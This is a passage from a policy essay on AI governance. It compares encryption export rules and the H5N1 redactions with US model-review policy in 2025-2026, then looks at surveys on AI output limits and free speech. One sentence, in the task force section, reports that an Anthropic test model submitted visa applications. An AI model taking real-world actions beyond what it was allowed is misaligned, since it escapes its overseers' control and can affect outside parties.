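Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the government restricted the export of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which irreversibly turn data into a short fingerprint. He thought the distinction absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build encryption around a hash function. The State Department classified Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish the program, a paper about it, or instructions for it in English, although it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

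Bernstein sued in 1995 and won repeatedly before Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco. The government moved the rules from the State Department to the Commerce Department, then appealed. Two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with Patel in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that source code, the text a programmer writes, is a language that people read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it also makes a computer do something. Fletcher replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this would not entitle officials to license speech.

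The judges objected most to how the licensing worked. An official could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. No deadline applied once an application reached the president, and the applicant could not ask a court to review the decision. The *Freedman* safeguards were meant to prevent these faults.

Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the version a machine runs. She also noted that courts might allow the government to stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger the nation, but the government hadn't made that argument. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep messages secret and have no interest in reading the code.

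The decision never became a binding precedent. As *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) explains, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in the meantime, and the rehearing never happened. McCullagh (2003) reported that Patel dismissed the lawsuit after officials assured her that they would not enforce parts of the remaining rules. In a separate case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit did hold that the First Amendment protects source code.

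*Bernstein* therefore gave judges and lawyers a persuasive argument about text that people write and read, and probably encouraged the government to retreat, but it did not fully establish that code is speech. It settled much less about AI model weights, which nobody can read as they would read text.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, most of them from infected birds. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes the fear that it would mutate and start to spread easily between people. Two teams with American government funding set out to learn whether it could. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands altered the virus's genes, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel between them through the air. Scientists use ferrets because the animals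 catch and spread influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison got a similar result by putting a mutated H5N1 gene into the influenza virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic.

*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier describing his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

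The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers. Its 25 voting members were experts in fields such as infectious disease, public health and national security. The board had no legal power to stop publication, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings and remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that selected researchers were to receive the full papers. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in the history of science.

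In January 2012 about 40 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. The pause lasted a year. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The American board met again in late March to consider revised versions of the papers. Fouchier now made it clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board concluded that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to cause harm, and that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

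The argument then moved from publication to the experiments themselves. During the March meeting, the White House issued a policy on research that people could misuse (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). It told federal agencies to review such work while it was under way, not only before publication. In 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments expected to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that halt in 2017 but required a review before funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy and suspended federal funding for the most dangerous work until that policy was ready.

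### Why the journals' dispute stayed among experts

The Clipper chip needed companies to build it and customers to buy it, and anyone who used a telephone could imagine an official listening. The biosecurity board needed only the agreement of two journals and two research teams. In Salter's terms, the biosecurity dispute was decided in the scientific and technocratic settings and didn't need to be decided in the popular one.

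Someone who doesn't study influenza loses very little when a journal removes a list of mutations. The request also favoured no political opinion, so neither party had much reason to fight it. The loudest public criticism came from people who wanted more restriction. *The New York Times* called the virus "an engineered doomsday" in an editorial that objected to the research itself. This doesn't prove that the public consented, because no comparable poll covered the redactions and people may not have been paying attention.

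The board also had a specific fear, that someone would use two named texts to make a virus capable of starting a pandemic. The experts could then argue about whether those texts would help, and new information changed some of their minds. The case for Clipper, by contrast, rested on the terrorists and drug dealers who might one day use encryption. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and supported the chip, told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI wasn't having much trouble with encryption at the time.

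Experts disagreed even though the claimed danger was specific. Many influenza researchers accepted that a pandemic would be terrible but disputed whether a virus that spread among ferrets would spread among people. Six board members still wanted to withhold parts of Fouchier's paper after seeing the revised version.

The proposed redactions were narrow, since the journals would have published the conclusions and removed only the method. The proposal lasted only a few months, but this was partly luck, because the board had set no end date. Officials also never found a workable way to send the full papers to approved scientists around the world. On the four questions, scientists largely accepted that the threat was real, disagreed about the redactions, and had good reason to doubt that the limits on them would work in practice.

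Scientists could trust the board more easily than privacy campaigners could trust the NSA, because the board included people from their own fields and gave reasons for its advice, which the journals could reject. Trust was weaker abroad. Fouchier's virus came from Indonesia, which had reason to resent an American committee deciding who could read about it. The Dutch government went further than the Americans and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. Like the US government in Bernstein's case, it treated publishing a text as exporting a weapon. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence and challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled against him in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

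### Where AI differs

These two cases cannot show which of their differences mattered most. The H5N1 request was narrower than the Clipper plan, but it also affected fewer people, concerned a more specific danger, came from a more trusted body and had no legal force in the United States. If the board had asked journals to withhold something that millions of people wanted, its careful wording might not have helped. After Covid, many Americans suspected that risky research had caused the pandemic, and experiments that had worried mainly specialists in 2012 became a partisan issue.

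A weapons filter on an AI chatbot resembles the H5N1 redactions in its purpose, but its reach is closer to Clipper's because it applies to every user. The biosecurity board could spend weeks on two papers, while a filter has to screen an enormous number of questions as they arrive. People it wrongly refuses get no explanation from a board and have nobody to appeal to.

Few people could have followed Fouchier's methods even with the full text, because the work required a well-equipped laboratory and years of training. A model that answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes may reduce the training needed, though not the equipment. This makes the case for withholding detailed help stronger for models than it was for the journals. But a filter is hard to enforce once a capable model's weights are public, much as export rules failed to stop people sharing encryption software in the 1990s.

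Testing a model for weapons knowledge before release is closer to what the biosecurity board did, because a small group of experts looks for a specific danger while the developer still has time to fix it.

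## How the US government rejected "safety" and then reviewed models for "security"

Within five months of returning to office, Donald Trump had cancelled the federal rules on AI safety testing, and his commerce secretary had removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing institute. A year later, the same administration was deciding when companies could release their most capable models. Because one administration held both positions, the case helps separate three things that might change a sceptic's mind about AI risk: new evidence, a more appealing word and a more trusted messenger.

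### Revocation, Paris and a new name

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The new order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", so the White House was already treating regulation and political slant as parts of one problem.

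On February 11, in the speech that included his "hand-wringing" remark, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors, much as Andreessen had argued about bootleggers. He also promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Vance was answering warnings about AI's dangers with his own warning that regulators threatened both the industry and free speech.

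On June 3 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the administration itself would later cite national security as its reason for reviewing models. Lutnick's department also told CAISI to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July the administration's AI Action Plan told federal scientists to remove misinformation and diversity from their guide to AI risks.

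On paper, this roughly matched what advocates of a narrow meaning of "safety" recommend. CAISI kept the work on weapons, and the government dropped much of the work on opinions. But for most of the next year, senior officials talked as though the remaining dangers were exaggerated too. Sacks, then at the White House, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

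### Whether Britain's new name changed the work

Britain had renamed its own institute first. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change.

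Those two statements are hard to reconcile on paper. When the British government set up the institute in November 2023, it promised to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle dropped the part about social harms. But the institute's best-known work had been testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start.

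Much of the institute's later work would have fitted its old name. It added a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, but it also kept studying how people might lose control of AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a subject that people worried about catastrophic risk have always called safety.

The institute also kept studying political speech. Its researchers joined university colleagues in an experiment in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025) that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Measuring whether a chatbot can change someone's opinion is different from deciding which opinions it may express, but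 a suspicious reader could see the first as preparation for the second.

So Britain mostly changed how it described the institute. The sentence about free speech probably mattered more than the new name, because critics could see from it what the institute would leave alone and could quote it if officials broke the promise. But it appears only in a press release, so a later minister could drop it without asking Parliament.

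### Claude Mythos and the return of testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave roughly 50 companies a preview but did not release the model to the public. When Anthropic proposed expanding access to 120 companies, the White House objected on security grounds, although the administration had previously mocked caution about AI. Officials also said they feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and its government customers, which Anthropic denied.

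Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos. On May 4 *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group on oversight, and that formal government review of new models was among the options. The next day Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change in approach.

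The change was smaller for the people doing the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with the institute in 2024, under Biden, and officials said the new partnerships were based on those, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). CAISI's parent agency, NIST, said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. In the technocratic setting, the testing programme continued despite the attack on its name, much as parts of Total Information Awareness continued after the Senate vote.

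Anthropic was poorly placed to persuade this administration, since it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. By May, one group of officials was removing Anthropic's models from government while another was trying to get more agencies access to Mythos. But officials did not need to trust Anthropic, because they could try the model themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

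### The executive order of June 2026

The administration took months to decide on a response. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, describes a debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and others who wanted to avoid new regulation. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version on June 2.

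The full text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
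3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have a model before the public did.

The word "safety" does not appear in the order. Trump also added a clause stating that the section on model review does not authorise mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* saw this as the end of proposals for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. But it also said that the order would create the measuring tool a mandatory system would need, and judged the order a sturdier basis for review than Biden's. The legal publication Just Security noted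 that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

### From voluntary testing to holding models back

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a liberal legal institute, called the result a chaotic ban on use by foreigners, and the American public lost access too. The department had used the same kind of power in the 1990s, when it required licences to export encryption software. The ban did not last, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable.

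OpenAI was next. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government, and said that officials had asked it to limit the launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to making such government control over access permanent. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad release.

Writers on the left and right now called the system licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with many friends in the administration, said that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, not even the officials who would grant it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, granted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate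 but criticized the fact that one president now controlled releases almost in secret. It said the new system was much larger than anything in Biden's order. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

The export controls did not strictly contradict Trump's promise not to require licences, although the Center says they did. The clause containing that promise covers only what the section on model review authorises, and the Commerce Department used other powers. This distinction does little to reassure developers, who know that if they decline a voluntary review, another department can stop them selling the model.

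In early August the White House finished the framework that the order had called for and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. People who had heard the details told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define those abilities or risks, and it excludes open models, which anyone can download.

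A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the large companies had read them while most open-source developers had not. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the rules were still unpublished on September 10, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on October 13. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article and is not a neutral observer.

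### The fear of blocking "woke" models

Many people who had never agreed with Sacks now feared speech control too. Critics quoted by Platformer worried that the administration would block the release of models whose answers it considered "woke". The Center for American Progress found it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, raised a similar concern without singling out any president. It argued that a government able to keep a company from earning revenue can extract concessions, and that even well-meant concessions can turn into restrictions on speech. It compared this to China, where the government decides which AI products people may use and what content those products may provide.

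Defenders of the review can reply that the NSA measures how well a model can hack, and that a model's answers about diversity programmes do not affect the result. Participation is officially voluntary. The exemption for open models also helps their case because users can still choose a model the government never reviewed, but it gives criminals the same option.

There is no public evidence that officials have held back any model because of its political answers. The interventions against Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 all followed security concerns. But the reply was more convincing on June 2 than two weeks later, after the Commerce Department had shown what could happen outside the voluntary process. The administration also had an order against "woke" AI in federal purchasing, so it plainly cared about models' political answers.

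CAISI had already examined political content once under its new name, in a September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The evaluation mostly covered performance and security, but it also found that the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as American models did. The American government has good reason to check whether foreign models spread propaganda, and CAISI did not forbid anyone to use DeepSeek's models. But a body that had supposedly left censorship behind was scoring political answers as part of a security evaluation. A future administration could apply the same method to an American model's answers about vaccines or immigration.

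Secrecy makes the fear hard to dismiss. The hacking tests probably have to stay classified, since publishing them would help attackers and let companies train models to pass. But officials could publish the list of dangers they look for and publicly promise to ignore lawful political answers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review, among other limits.

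### The president's statements in autumn 2026

On September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed a voluntary agreement on AI controls with the heads of leading AI companies. Its terms include independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". But Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

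Independent auditors are fairly similar to the embedded evaluators Sacks had attacked eleven days earlier, though auditors don't have to work inside the company all year. The similarity suggests that Sacks did not speak for the whole administration, or that the companies' consent mattered.

Trump changed the vocabulary again by ordering federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). People who fear human extinction from AI have used "superintelligence" for decades to mean a machine far more capable than any person. Trump seems to have chosen the word because it sounded impressive, which shows how much a word's associations can depend on who uses it.

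On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to work out how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as the other head. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opened an inquiry into censorship by technology companies in 2025. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm. A conservative who suspects that AI safety is a progressive project would find it hard to say the same of this group. Trump also promised that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

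The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force ordered a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". These subjects nearly match the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53. Michael is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The leaders had already warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

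The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton may instead let the industry set up a body to write its own standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

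These remarks are more consistent than they sound. On the four questions, Trump accepted that some threats were real, chiefly hacking, but ridiculed the idea of extinction. He accepted voluntary agreements and one-off interventions as measures, but rejected general laws. He accepted having his own officials in charge. He showed the least interest in limits on their power, which only a law could reliably provide.

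Such a law became more likely when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation was now much more likely, though AI did not seem to have decided many races. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

### Evidence, word or messenger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the language Americans in authority used about AI before most of these events. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press, and marked passages with 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". Like Corry, they distinguished the language of threats and enemies from that of risk and precaution.

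Biden's 2023 order mostly used the language of risk. Regulation made up about 20 percent of its coded passages and militarization less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up almost 11 percent and regulation about 3 percent. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Scientific organizations more often presented humanity as the thing in danger, and two of the 25 texts analyzed did not treat AI as a security issue.

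The researchers think an institution's language depends largely on its job. They considered whether it also depends on the party in power, since most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term, but found the evidence inconclusive. Their comparison can't easily separate the two explanations, because the commission's report and Biden's order differ in institution, president and year. An order Trump issued in 2020 was closer to risk language.

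Trump's June 2026 order fits the pattern for security agencies. It refers to "threats" and "adversaries", and uses "risk" only in a phrase about insiders who might leak a company's secrets. The study also associates threat language with secrecy and action outside the usual rules, which fits the unpublished framework and the sudden export controls. The study recommended treating AI as a matter of risk and bringing it into ordinary policymaking. But the Trump administration had heard AI described in risk language for years, and had responded by revoking the order that used it.

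Of the three explanations, a demonstrated capability best fits the timing. The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, but senior officials' attitude hardly changed until Mythos appeared ten months later, and then they acted within weeks. The scope of the June 2026 order also supports this explanation. Biological weapons are as much a security matter as hacking, so if the "security" label had been enough, the order would probably have covered both. It covered only hacking, the capability officials had just seen demonstrated.

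But other things also changed that spring. Sacks, the most prominent sceptic, had left his White House post in March, and Platformer points out that public anger about data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. Either could have made officials more willing to listen. But Sacks still had enough influence in May to help delay the order, so his departure can't fully explain the change.

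The friendlier word "security" made it easier for officials to act, but it explains less about why they did. Nobody had to admit that Biden had been right about safety testing, because CAISI was doing it under another name and for another stated reason. But Lutnick's attack on "national security" a year earlier, as cover for censorship, shows that the phrase has no special power to reassure.

The warning came from a company that Trump disliked, but the NSA could check it, and trust in the NSA seems to have mattered more than trust in the company. Presidents trust the NSA more than the public does, though, as the Clipper chip showed, and its secret tests can't reassure an outsider who wonders what else the reviewers want. The order also gave a role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which conservatives had accused of censoring election posts. The Foundation for American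 Innovation and the James Madison Institute worried about licensing rather than censorship, so an agency's reputation for censorship may matter less when its work is plainly about hacking.

The science advisers' report on biosecurity should help distinguish between the explanations. If the administration begins to review models for help with pathogens before anyone has shown it a biological equivalent of Mythos, then the language of security and the backing of security agencies can be enough to persuade it without a demonstration. If it waits for a demonstration, advocates who want precautions against a first attack will have to find a safe way to show officials that one is possible.

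## Do people regard limits on AI output as limits on speech?

Senior American officials took AI testing seriously after seeing what one model could do to software, but most voters will never see a demonstration like that. They are more likely to encounter AI safety when a chatbot won't answer a question or when people argue about fake videos of politicians. If they see limits on AI output as limits on speech, Sacks has a large potential audience. Surveys since 2024 suggest that most people don't see them that way when choosing a product, but become much warier when a question mentions the government.

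### Safety as a feature of a product

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey that asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans what mattered to them when choosing an AI service. Respondents rated four aims from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). They also said how far they agreed with two statements about free speech: that everybody should be free to say publicly what they believe to be true, and that people should be able to express any idea, however controversial.

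| What the AI service offers | Average rating, US | Average rating, Germany | Free-speech link, US | Free-speech link, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Encouragement of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

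The free-speech link is how much the rating differs with each extra point of support for free speech, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, politics and use of AI. The link is statistically reliable for all four ratings among Germans, but only for accuracy among Americans.

In Germany, people who cared more about free speech rated safety higher, and in the United States support for free speech was unrelated to safety ratings. Both results count against the idea that people hear safety measures as speech control, which would have led those who care most about free speech to rate safety lowest. The small positive link of 0.08 reported for the two countries combined comes from the Germans, so it doesn't show that American free-speech supporters are especially keen on safety.

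Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard what a machine writes as equivalent to human speech. That is plausible, but the two statements about free speech may also be so easy to agree with that agreeing with them doesn't distinguish the people who would object. The average American scored 5.56 out of 7 on them. Americans' support for free speech didn't predict opposition even to the last aim, a service that encourages positive social values, which sounds closer to propaganda than the other aims.

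Politics made little difference to how Americans rated safety. Gender mattered far more, with women rating it about 0.7 points higher than men did. Conservatives rated reducing bias lower than liberals did, by roughly two-thirds of a point between the two ends of the political scale. People who want to reserve "safety" for grave dangers would expect this pattern, since they think arguments about diversity make the word divisive. The Americans answered between March 1 and 6, little more than a week after Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Without an earlier survey to compare, nobody can say whether that episode lowered the ratings, but it hadn't eliminated support for safety measures.

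The survey has two limitations. It asked respondents what they wanted from a service, and people can want limits in a service they use without wanting those limits imposed on everyone. The safety item also mixes the two meanings of "safety", so a rating of 7 could reflect concern about nerve gas or about racist jokes.

### Offensive content and political deepfakes

*Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports the results of a survey that YouGov and its partners ran in 33 countries in October 2024. The survey was for The Future of Free Speech, Jacob Mchangama's think tank. Support for free speech in general ranged from 54 to 88 percent across the countries. But fewer than half the respondents in every country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, according to Mchangama's essay for FIRE. Approval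 of political deepfakes didn't exceed 38 percent in any country.

American support for free speech fell between 2021 and 2024. Only 21.5 percent of Americans tolerated sensitive AI-generated content such as deepfakes of politicians, and 53 percent wanted the government to regulate AI-generated speech, according to Reason's *Free Speech Support Is Eroding in America*.

Low approval of deepfakes is weak evidence of attitudes to opinion, because a deepfake shows a real person saying something they never said, and people can object to that as a kind of fraud. The question about the flag is more useful because it keeps the insult the same and changes only the tool. Mchangama told the journalist Angele Latham that a majority of Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but a much smaller share would allow it through AI-generated content. This supports Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's guess about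 machine output more directly than their own American data do.

Comparisons between countries also hint that people view limits on AI output differently from limits on speech. Pakistan ranks near the bottom for general support for free speech, but NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* lists it with India among the countries most permissive towards AI-generated speech. The Future of Free Speech (2025) also found that larger shares of people wanted no regulation, or wanted to leave it to the companies, for social media than for AI. For AI, joint regulation by governments and companies was the most popular choice everywhere except Taiwan.

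None of this refutes Mchangama. Offending a religion or insulting a flag is lawful in most democracies, so people who want AI stopped from doing either are asking for speech control, whatever they would call it. Mchangama finds the results alarming for this reason, and argues that democracies have to protect some freedoms even from majorities. But the results give reason to doubt that the public will resist AI safety once it recognises a limit on speech, because many people seem to recognise the limit and approve of it.

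### What changes when officials make the rules

In a May 2025 poll for FIRE, Morning Consult asked 2,005 registered American voters about AI in election campaigns, with more direct questions about government. FIRE reports in *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) that 60 percent thought sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it would. But when they had to choose, 47 percent put free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content slipped through, and 37 percent put stopping deceptive content first.

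Most voters also feared that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of themselves. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reports that 45 percent were very or extremely concerned. Mchangama's essay reports that 69 percent were at least moderately concerned. FIRE's press release gives 81 percent, presumably by including those who were only slightly concerned.

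The essay also sets the 47 percent who chose free speech beside 41 percent who said that protecting people from misinformation was more important. The second figure comes from a separate question, which asked voters how well a statement described their thoughts, so the two groups can overlap. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77 percent thought free speech should be the government's main priority in AI laws, while 74 percent thought it more important to protect people from misinformation than to protect free speech. Those figures add up to 151 percent, so at least 51 percent of voters must have agreed with both. FIRE's press release gives 63 percent for the first statement, perhaps because it leaves out lukewarm answers. With that figure, the overlap is still at least 37 percent.

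Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other. Some voters may have agreed with whatever statement the pollster gave them. Others probably value free speech until they think of a particular lie. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* describes research that fits the second explanation. In one survey, 74 percent of Americans called free speech a core value, but people across the political spectrum wanted to suppress information they saw as false or harmful and without redeeming value.

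A voter can also hold both attitudes consistently by judging the content and the censor separately. Two-thirds of voters in FIRE's poll said it would be unacceptable to make a realistic political ad showing a candidate at an event the candidate never attended. Someone may want such an ad taken down but not want the candidate's allies in government to decide which videos are fake. In terms of the four questions, this voter accepts that the threat is real and perhaps accepts the measure, but distrusts the body that would apply it and wants firm limits on its power.

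FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, chose the questions. It also asked about elections, where officials have an obvious reason to silence critics. Respondents might have been less suspicious in a poll about chatbots and pathogens.

In January 2026, FIRE surveyed 1,000 American adults in the closest thing to a repeat of the May 2025 poll. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports that 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned about people's everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating human expression that involves AI. The two polls used different samples and wording, so they don't show a trend.

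In FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026), about 41 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that officials could use laws on AI-generated content to suppress criticism of elected officials. Fewer were as concerned about laws that would stop a comedian from using AI for parody (25 percent) or about people sharing less on social media (20 percent). The lower concern about parody suggests that Americans don't object to every limit on AI output as a limit on speech, and that they mainly fear politicians will use these laws to protect themselves.

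Most respondents in the same poll also distrusted the likely enforcers. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence that Donald Trump would protect their First Amendment rights, and 53 percent said the same of Gavin Newsom, who signed California's deepfake laws.

Requiring labels on AI content leaves officials less to decide, and it is popular. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in May that 73.7 percent of respondents wanted campaigns to always disclose when they had used AI to write or generate their messages. That support may not extend to labels on satire. Judge Mendez pointed out, when he struck down one of Newsom's laws, that a compulsory label can ruin a joke.

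### Whether chatbots seem to take sides

People who accept limits on AI in principle may still think companies apply them unfairly. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this by asking Americans to compare chatbots' answers to political questions without knowing which model had written them. In the study, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

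Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant towards the Democrats in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

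People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in those of Elon Musk's xAI, although that company advertises its lack of bias. Google's models seemed the least slanted, about a year after the outrage over the images Gemini generated. A company's political reputation is evidently a poor guide to how slanted its answers seem to people who can't see the company's name.

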